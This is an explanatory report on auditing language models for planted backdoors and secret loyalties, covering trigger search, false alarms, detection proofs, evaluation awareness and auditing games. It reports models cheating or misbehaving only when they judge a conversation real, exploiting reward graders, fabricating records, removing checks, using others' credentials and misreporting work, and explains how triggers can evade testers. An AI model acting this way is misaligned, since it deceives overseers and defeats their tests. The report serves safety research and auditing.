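The most important limit is that the bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. An attacker can choose a trigger that has almost no chance of appearing in that distribution, such as a string of 16 random letters and digits, of which there are about 5 × 10²⁸. A million prompts without misbehavior then correctly show that the model almost never misbehaves on prompts like the tester's, but the attacker can still set off the payload at any time by typing the string.

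*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past applications held back from training, and the model passes. The company then sells customers advice on which few digits of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get a loan approved. These altered applications are too rare among ordinary ones to affect the accuracy check.

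An attacker who can't type the trigger has fewer triggers to choose from. Norvik wants the assistant to favor it when other people use the assistant, so the trigger has to occur naturally in their conversations. A tester who samples real conversations would encounter it as often as the public does, so 3/p is a fair estimate of how many conversations to sample. Sampling doesn't help if the trigger is an account detail or a date that will appear only after the test.

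### False alarms

Running millions of prompts requires an automated judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes can outnumber the real hits. Suppose p is one in a million and the tester runs 3 million prompts. About three answers will contain the payload. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary answers, it will flag about 3,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged answer in 1,000 is real. For at least half of the flagged answers to be real, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary answer per million.

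Judges in published work are less accurate than that. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge with hand labels on 50 conversations and found five disagreements, all cases where the judge had reported a loyalty that wasn't there. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of conversation, so the 10% is not an estimate of the error rate on ordinary chat. In their simpler audits, they checked every flagged answer by hand, which was practical because each combination of model, method and level of auditor knowledge produced only 30 answers.

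Reviewing 3,000 flagged answers is also practical, and a tester can remove many of them automatically. Running each flagged prompt another 20 times takes about 60,000 queries, 2% of the original number. A real trigger with a 70% activation rate should produce the payload about 14 times in 20, while many of the judge's mistakes won't recur. The tester can also run the same prompts through a clean model and discard those that get the same suspicious answer.

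These checks work well when the payload is unmistakable, such as an uploaded password. They work badly when the payload is a recommendation of Norvik, because a clean model might also recommend it and reviewers may disagree about whether the recommendation was fair. A single hit is then weak evidence, and the tester needs to estimate how often the tested model and a clean one each recommend Norvik.

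A search based on token probabilities has a similar problem. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) looks for sequences to which a model gives unusually high probability. It reports that some planted triggers left only a weak signature while harmless sequences scored highly, so the method could not catch most triggers without also flagging many harmless sequences.

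### Why wrong guesses give no direction

A search can be quick even in a huge space if the tester can tell from each guess whether they are getting closer. Suppose a three-token trigger made the payload slightly more likely whenever one token was correct and in the right place. The tester could then find the tokens one at a time in at most 3 × 130,000 = 390,000 queries, compared with up to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ for guessing all three at once.

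Whether a model gives this kind of signal depends on its training. Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, which suggests that many models with fixed-phrase backdoors give this signal. Attackers can remove it by training the model to respond normally to near misses. A tester who has two of the three trigger tokens then gets the same ordinary answer as a tester who has none.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how quickly a search gets harder as a trigger requires more strings to appear together. Kaneko planted triggers that required between one and ten strings, and included training examples with some of the strings missing. Piccolo, an existing search tool that uses a model's weights, then looked for inputs likely to contain the trigger. Kaneko trained a second model on these inputs to recognize the trigger condition.

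With one or two required strings, this worked with as few examples as when the correct labels were available. With three to eight, the second model needed about three times as many examples. With ten, it usually failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Piccolo also knew the exact payload, so its task was easier than the one a tester with query access usually faces.

Log-probabilities can help a tester who knows the payload. As the tester's guesses get closer to the trigger, the payload's probability might rise from one in a billion to one in a million, even though the payload almost certainly wouldn't appear in the visible answers. A tester who doesn't know the payload doesn't know which output's probability to track.

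### Sweeping through conditions and principals

When testers suspect a secret loyalty, they look for a pair: a situation and a beneficiary. If there are 50 plausible situations, such as "the user works in government procurement", and 200 plausible beneficiaries, there are 10,000 pairs to test. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits, each a conversation conducted by an investigator agent, for each combination of model and auditor knowledge. Running 20 audits on every pair would take 200,000 audits.

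A well-funded developer could audit 10,000 candidate triggers 20 times each. If an audit takes five minutes, running 100 in parallel would finish the job in about a week. The larger problem is deciding which candidates are real. Suppose the right candidate produces the payload in half of its audits, which is near the rate that Lamerton and Roger saw when the auditor knew both the condition and the principal, and wrong candidates produce something similar in 10% of theirs. If the tester flags every candidate with at least eight suspicious audits out of 20, the right one has an 87% chance of being flagged, and about four wrong ones will be flagged too. With fewer audits per candidate, the tester would have to accept more false leads or a greater chance of missing the real trigger.

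Sweeping in two stages reduces the total to about 111,000 audits under the same assumptions, with little loss of accuracy. The tester runs five audits per candidate, drops every candidate with no suspicious result, and completes the 20 audits for the rest. If the right principal produces some sign of loyalty even without the right condition, as it sometimes did for Lamerton and Roger, the tester can sweep the 200 principals alone with 4,000 audits.

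These calculations assume that the true condition and principal are on the list. If an attacker requires two of the 50 conditions at once, the number of candidates rises from 10,000 to 245,000, and the sweep needs 4.9 million audits. Wrong candidates may also produce loyal-looking answers in far more than 10% of audits. One of Lamerton and Roger's untrained models did so in 70% of its audits when the auditor knew what to look for, and no sweep could have distinguished a real loyalty from that background rate.

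### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition in which teams searched language models for the triggers of planted backdoors, which the organizers called trojans. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the competition's other track asked teams to get undesirable behavior from a model that had learned to avoid it.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger track of a competition. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, which had 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model print one of 100 target strings, with ten triggers per target. Teams received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could use the model's weights and up to two days of computing on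 one A100 graphics processor.

The organizers scored entries on recall and REASR. Recall measured how closely each planted trigger matched the most similar one a team had submitted, based on shared words and phrases. REASR measured how closely the model's output matched the target when given the team's triggers, so a team could do well on it with strings that nobody had planted.

| Entry | Recall | REASR |
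|---|---|---|
| Winning team, using a method called GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| GCG in its published form | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, another published method | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Three baseline methods | 0.105–0.131 | 0.030–0.056 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | Not reported |

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best recall, 0.167, was only 0.027 above a random baseline of 0.14. Random sentences score about as well as the winners because they share some words with the real triggers by accident, so a recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that the winners found a sixth of the triggers. The scores give no evidence that any team recovered the planted triggers better than chance, and the paper questions whether existing methods for reconstructing triggers are suitable for reliable audits.

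Producing the target strings was easy by comparison. Maloyan and colleagues report that most teams reached nearly 100% on this score, and that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which change a prompt at random and keep the changes that help, could do it without access to the weights. The models responded to many strings that the organizers hadn't planted. A tester who uses optimization to find a strange string that makes a model print something harmful therefore can't conclude that somebody planted a backdoor, since the string may be an unintended trigger.

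The planted triggers also didn't stand out among the strings that worked. Competitors tried several ways of scoring candidates, and the planted triggers often didn't score highest even among closely similar strings. The organizers made them more distinct for the final round, but this only partly solved the problem. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar wrote *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) as members of a team that won one of the tracks. Maloyan and colleagues credit them with finding that a search for one target went faster if it started from a known trigger for another, even when the two had nothing visible in common.

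The teams had far more information than a tester with query access. They knew every payload, had 200 example triggers and could examine the weights. Maloyan and colleagues point out that a real defender might not know the exact payloads or any of the triggers, and might not have the model's weights from before the tampering. But the contest allowed little computation and is now three years old, and methods that read triggers from weights have since improved on small models. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how well white-box searches work today than about how hard it is to tell the planted trigger from other strings that also produce the payload.

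### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Testers can also use a small test to estimate how a model will behave on many more prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behavior. A model may comply with a request only once in 1,000 attempts, so prompts that all look safe when sampled once can have different elicitation probabilities.

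To forecast the worst case, the researchers convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which rises with P. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. A test of 1,000 prompts can thus estimate the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt among 100,000.

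They tested this on Claude models, using another language model to write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time over that range, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores. The largest extrapolations were by a factor of 1,000.

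The method also worked for choices that might indicate misalignment, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers gave a model various system prompts and measured how often it chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behavior in open-ended conversations.

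These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real prompts, and that the few highest scores in the test follow the same line as the highest scores in real use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. A backdoor with a sharp condition violates the second assumption even if the first holds.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10 million. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 2 in 100,000 for the worst of a million prompts. But if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, its real elicitation probability is the activation rate, perhaps 70%. The test had only a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt, and the other scores would have given no evidence of the trigger.

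The method should do better on accidental triggers and leaky backdoors, where misbehavior gradually becomes more likely as a prompt gets closer to the condition. Jones and colleagues did not test it on planted backdoors. The method also requires testers to define the behavior in advance. To measure very small probabilities, they need log-probabilities as well, because estimating a probability of one in ten million by sampling would take tens of millions of answers.

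### What theorists have proved about detection

Better search methods might be possible, but none would find certain backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A malicious trainer can take any classifier and make a backdoored version with a secret key. The key lets the trainer change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. Without the key, a tester who can query both versions cannot find even one input on which they differ.

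The proof assumes that the tester is limited to a feasible amount of computation, formally polynomial time. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Under these assumptions, the result covers every test that works by querying the model, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A matched control wouldn't help, because the tester in the theorem already has the clean model. Even a tester who sees some working triggers can't use them to make new ones.

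The same paper contains stronger results for two simple kinds of neural network whose first layer is random. For these, a tester who has the weights and the training data still can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. Language models have a different structure and training process, so these results don't apply to them directly.

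The result about queries carries over to language models more easily because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works, and a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs is effectively classifying them. A provider could even put the check for a secret signature in ordinary software that surrounds the model, and an outside tester couldn't tell whether the check was there or in the model. Kaneko also cites work from 2024 in which researchers wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. These results show what a skilled attacker who controls the model could build, but they don't imply that backdoors from poisoned training data are equally hard to find.

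Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize a trigger on sight. Since the earlier result can make it impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, they give the defender a particular input as well as a full description of the model. Their definition takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function, which stands for a clean model.
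2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, and that differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must belong to the same class, such as all networks of a certain size. A defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of at most about 1 − c × VC × ε or 50%, whichever is higher. Here c is a constant and VC is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can therefore succeed reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

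Rare triggers are harder to find by trying prompts but easier to recognize when they appear in an input. A function with a backdoor that changes its answer on only a tiny share of inputs must be unusual for its class. The defender can train new functions from that class on samples from the suspect one and take their majority answer on the input. The new functions probably won't have learned the rare exception, so the majority answer shows what the suspect function would have answered without the backdoor. This defense is guaranteed to work only if the backdoor is rare enough relative to the class's VC dimension, which grows with the number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that alter an extremely small share of inputs.

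When the defender has limited computing power, whether they can recognize triggers depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. If an algorithm can learn every function in a class efficiently from examples, a defender can also recognize triggers efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to evaluate the tree once. But the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defense, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that two versions with the same behavior are indistinguishable. Nobody has proved whether trained language models have an efficient defense.

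The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could choose their own trigger, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Real attackers can choose, so the theorem offers limited reassurance. The researchers are mainly interested in models that learn by themselves to cooperate only when they seem to be in training, and the trigger isn't chosen at random in that case either. The researchers suspect that a defense based on retraining could repeat the process that caused the fault, and they hope for methods that examine how the model reaches its answer. A tester with only query access can't use such methods.

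Kaneko's theorem covers the more common case, in which the attacker only supplies poisoned training examples. If a model can learn the trigger condition from these examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it with the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned examples alone to install a condition that is cryptographically hard to learn.

Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. One trigger condition was met when the number at a secret position in a list of 16 was at least 512. After 10,000 examples, the attackers' models recognized it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. For a condition that mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

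The defender in these experiments trained a fresh copy of the base model on the labeled examples. Staff who can't look inside the suspect model could in principle do the same, if they had enough examples and could train a similar model. The theorem doesn't help them get the examples, and Kaneko describes getting them as the only remaining barrier for poisoned-data backdoors. A trigger phrase of three random words is practically impossible to guess, even though it is very easy to learn from examples.

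Triggered examples may come from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack. The number a defender needs depends on the trigger. For the secret-position condition, defenders with 100 triggered examples reached only 51% to 59% accuracy. If the trigger were a fixed phrase, a single logged attack would contain all of it.

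## When a model can tell a test from real use

The calculations in the previous section assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from an ordinary user. That assumption fails if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in tests. The model then misbehaves when a conversation looks real, a condition that is common in real use but rare in tests.

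Testers who miss a rare trigger may eventually find it by running more tests. If the model can tell when it is being tested, though, their sample is biased, because it leaves out the kind of conversation in which the model misbehaves. More tests of the same kind then make the estimated rate of misbehavior more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

### How detection biases a measured rate

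Suppose the purchasing assistant sometimes claims to have checked a supplier's references when it hasn't. It does this in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 95% of tests correctly and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests. It therefore makes false claims in 0.1% of test conversations (5% of 2%) and 1.9% of real ones (95% of 2%). The table shows what a tester would typically find.

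| Test conversations | False claims found | Estimated rate (95% confidence interval) | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% (0.003–0.56) | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% (0.05–0.18) | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% (0.08–0.12) | 1.9% |

If the assistant recognized every test, the tester would find no misbehavior in 10,000 tests, and the rule of three would put the rate below 0.03%.

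The size of the error follows from a simple formula. Let t be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and r the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let a be its rate of misbehavior when it takes a conversation for real, and b its rate when it takes one for a test. Then:

rate in use − rate in tests = (t − r) × (a − b)

In the example, the error is 0.90 × 2%, or 1.8 percentage points. It doesn't depend on the number of tests. The error is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both. If the model behaves worse in tests, the error is negative and the tests overstate the problem.

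A tester needs to know whether the model can detect tests and whether it behaves differently when it detects one. Researchers also count how often models mention being tested, which is easier to observe but is not enough to answer either question.

### Whether models can tell

Researchers usually measure whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it a transcript and asking which one it comes from. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Models are scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

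Li and colleagues updated the benchmark with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or to a scorer, and scored the transcript by its share of "test" answers. The 12 models they tried scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model scored best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

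The choice of questions and transcripts affects these scores. Questions that worked well for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08. About 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed came from which model had written them, and all the models rated conversations written by Claude as more natural. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

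Detection can be much easier with the tests that developers actually use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, and mislabeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If the purchasing assistant acted on judgments this accurate, it would make false claims in about 0.02% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations.

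Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can tell when they are under evaluation. Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether models mention it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes refers to a test. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how often this happened during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, when reinforcement learning was used to improve its skills before any safety training. On tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On tests of skill, the share stayed at zero.

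OpenAI followed this up in March 2026 with a study of a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. Metagaming increased on tests of both skill and alignment. It increased even in a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of answers on two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

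The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research and counted how often they mentioned that the scenario might be a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first and 12.7% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. A mention doesn't mean that the model had decided it was in a test, since many models went on to treat the scenario as real.

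System cards, which are developers' reports on new models, show that some models comment on being tested more often than earlier ones did. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does this significantly more than earlier models. Measures can disagree, though. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found more such comments from that model than from recent models, while its automated audits showed the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the audit figure was wrong.

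A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues found that models that don't reason before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. In OpenAI's March study, on a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming (reasoning about the grading) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of skills training and the release of o3, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or only to stop writing about the grading. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

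### Whether behavior changes

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by varying only the evidence that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The experiment used one task and ran over a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

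Telling a model that nobody is watching can have a similar effect. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule requiring them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when a prompt suggested that somebody might monitor their answers.

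Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

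The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Those that correctly guessed it was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. The second group presumably mistook the warning for such an instruction. The researchers caution that the real sessions matched the tests only approximately. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues that the overall rate of awareness is a poor guide to behavior and that testers should report what the model thinks they are testing.

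A model can also recognize a test without changing its behavior. During o3's skills training, metagaming increased greatly, but misbehavior on a task about falsifying a survey fluctuated and ended near where it began.

For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations to try to measure test awareness that affects the model's choices. An investigator reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly signs of test awareness were linked to something the model did. The share of audit transcripts with a high score was 43%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't use the 43% to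 work out how far to adjust Anthropic's other test results.

### Misbehavior that nobody planted

Tests can mislead even when a model doesn't recognize them, if they come from one kind of context and the misbehavior occurs in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training tasks were scored and had become misaligned more generally. After safety training on chat prompts, it appeared aligned in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. This difference arose without a planted trigger, because the safety training had covered only chat prompts.

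Dubiński and colleagues reproduced this pattern on a smaller scale. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, which made the models broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then passed standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data.

Inoculation prompting, a common preventive measure, had the same weakness. In the bad training examples, trainers add a statement that makes the behavior acceptable, for instance that the user wants insecure code. This prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the added statement then triggered it. So did harmless system prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on answers the model had written itself, or including reasoning in the examples, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

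Changing the test prompts can reveal misalignment that earlier tests missed. In the original research on this kind of misalignment, models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching showed no broader misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

Even harmless training data can cause such problems. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learn a suitable response in one context and also give it in a similar-looking context where it is harmful. The researchers found that the original model already represented the two contexts similarly, so training that changed its answers in one also changed them in the other.

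A tester can often guess what kinds of tasks the training data included. Asking standard questions as code, inside an agent task, or with a typical training system prompt would cover the cases above.

### What ordinary tests still catch

Tests can find a problem if the model also misbehaves in conversations it takes for tests. In the formula, b is the rate at which it does so. If b is 5%, a tester should see about 50 cases in 1,000 test conversations, even if the model recognizes every test.

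In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and communicating its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which the reports don't name.

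The reports give no rates, so they don't show how common the problems were or whether the model would have behaved better or worse in real use. But the decision shows that a developer can learn enough from tests to stop a release. A better score than the previous model's would have been harder to interpret, because a newer model may also be better at recognizing the test.

Automated auditors with a lot of computing power also find serious problems. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) adds that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the problems occur in real use.

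### Making tests more realistic

Telling a model that it is talking to real users does little to convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt said they were deployed still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. With no system prompt, their estimates were similar or higher.

Souly and colleagues tried to make their simulator resemble real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They studied the requests Claude Code sends to its model and copied its tools and system prompt. They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one from the institute's own use of Claude Code and one from the simulator, and asked which was the test. When both involved everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time.

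When the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models could identify the tests, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. A more realistic simulation can't remove this clue. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but its researchers note that a model might sabotage work only when confident that nobody would catch it, or only after some other trigger.

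Another approach is to have the auditing model criticize and rewrite each of its messages before sending it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures the result by having a judge compare an audit with a real transcript. A win rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Rewriting raised the win rate from 10% to 26% in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the rewritten audits followed their instructions less closely and elicited less concerning behavior than other audits that used the same amount of compute, so it is unclear whether the model behaves better in realistic situations or the audits had become less demanding.

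Testers can also build tests from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue a real agent session from partway through. Williams and colleagues used a simpler method they call deployment simulation. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.

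This greatly narrowed the gap in detection. On each of three measures of evaluation awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. GPT-5.2 would therefore have identified at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the standard ones. At a 14% detection rate, the purchasing assistant would make false claims in 1.7% of simulated conversations and 1.9% of real ones.

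The method also gave useful forecasts of how often a released model would misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests built from difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each problem would stay as common as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems.

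Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5% once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

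Deployment simulation could also find a trigger that nobody has thought of, if it occurs in ordinary traffic. In the earlier example, the assistant pushed Norvik in about 3.5 of every 100,000 conversations, just above the lowest rate at which Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior (3 in 100,000). But their auditor would have to recognize three or four biased recommendations among 100,000 replies. The ChatGPT data also excluded employees, business accounts and the API, so the method would miss a model that treats employees differently, and the data probably left out most procurement officers.

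Outside testers can apply the same method to public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. The researchers note that neither source helps much with failures too rare to appear in the sample, and that old conversations may not elicit failures that depend on a new model's tools.

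## Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and auditors, who may be people or an investigator agent, try to identify the behavior without seeing how the first group trained the model. The first group knows the answer, so it can count how often the auditors get it right. Researchers can't score an audit of an ordinary released model this way, because an auditor who finds nothing may have missed a fault or may be testing a sound model.

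Scores from different auditing games aren't directly comparable. Some researchers report the share of single answers in which a model revealed its planted behavior, and others report the share of whole investigations in which the auditor identified it. A model that reveals the behavior in 3% of its answers has about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 30 answers, so it can score low on the first measure and high on the second.

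### The Marks auditing game

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues reported an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human raters during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 of these biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

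*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The model those teams audited showed its odd habits in ordinary answers, which gave them a starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way. In one of their sample conversations, the assistant explains photosynthesis, gives its efficiency both as a percentage and as odds, and ends by recommending two documentaries. An auditor who reads a few dozen such answers can notice the habits, but working out that they have a common cause is harder.

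In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator agent solved the same game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its activations, so it achieved even these scores with much more than query access.

### Writing outside the assistant's turn

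A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin. Safety training mostly shapes what the model writes as the assistant, so auditors can sometimes learn more by making it write something else. They commonly do this in three ways.

In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the answer and the model continues it. The purchasing assistant would probably deny having a secret loyalty if asked. But if its answer already begins with "My loyalty is to", a denial no longer fits, so the model has to supply a name. The name could be Norvik, but a clean model would also have to write something there.

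In user-turn sampling, also called user persona sampling, the tester ends the text with the marker that opens a user's message, and the model then writes what it predicts a user would say. These invented users may resemble the ones in its training conversations. If the purchasing assistant was trained on thousands of chats with government buyers, it might invent such buyers unusually often, which would suggest the trigger to a tester who had not thought of it.

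Raw text completion removes the markers altogether. The tester supplies the opening of a passage, and the model continues it as it would any document. A model that learned about its own behavior from documents may reproduce parts of those documents. Marks and colleagues used a version called third-person sampling, in which the passage describes the assistant as someone else would.

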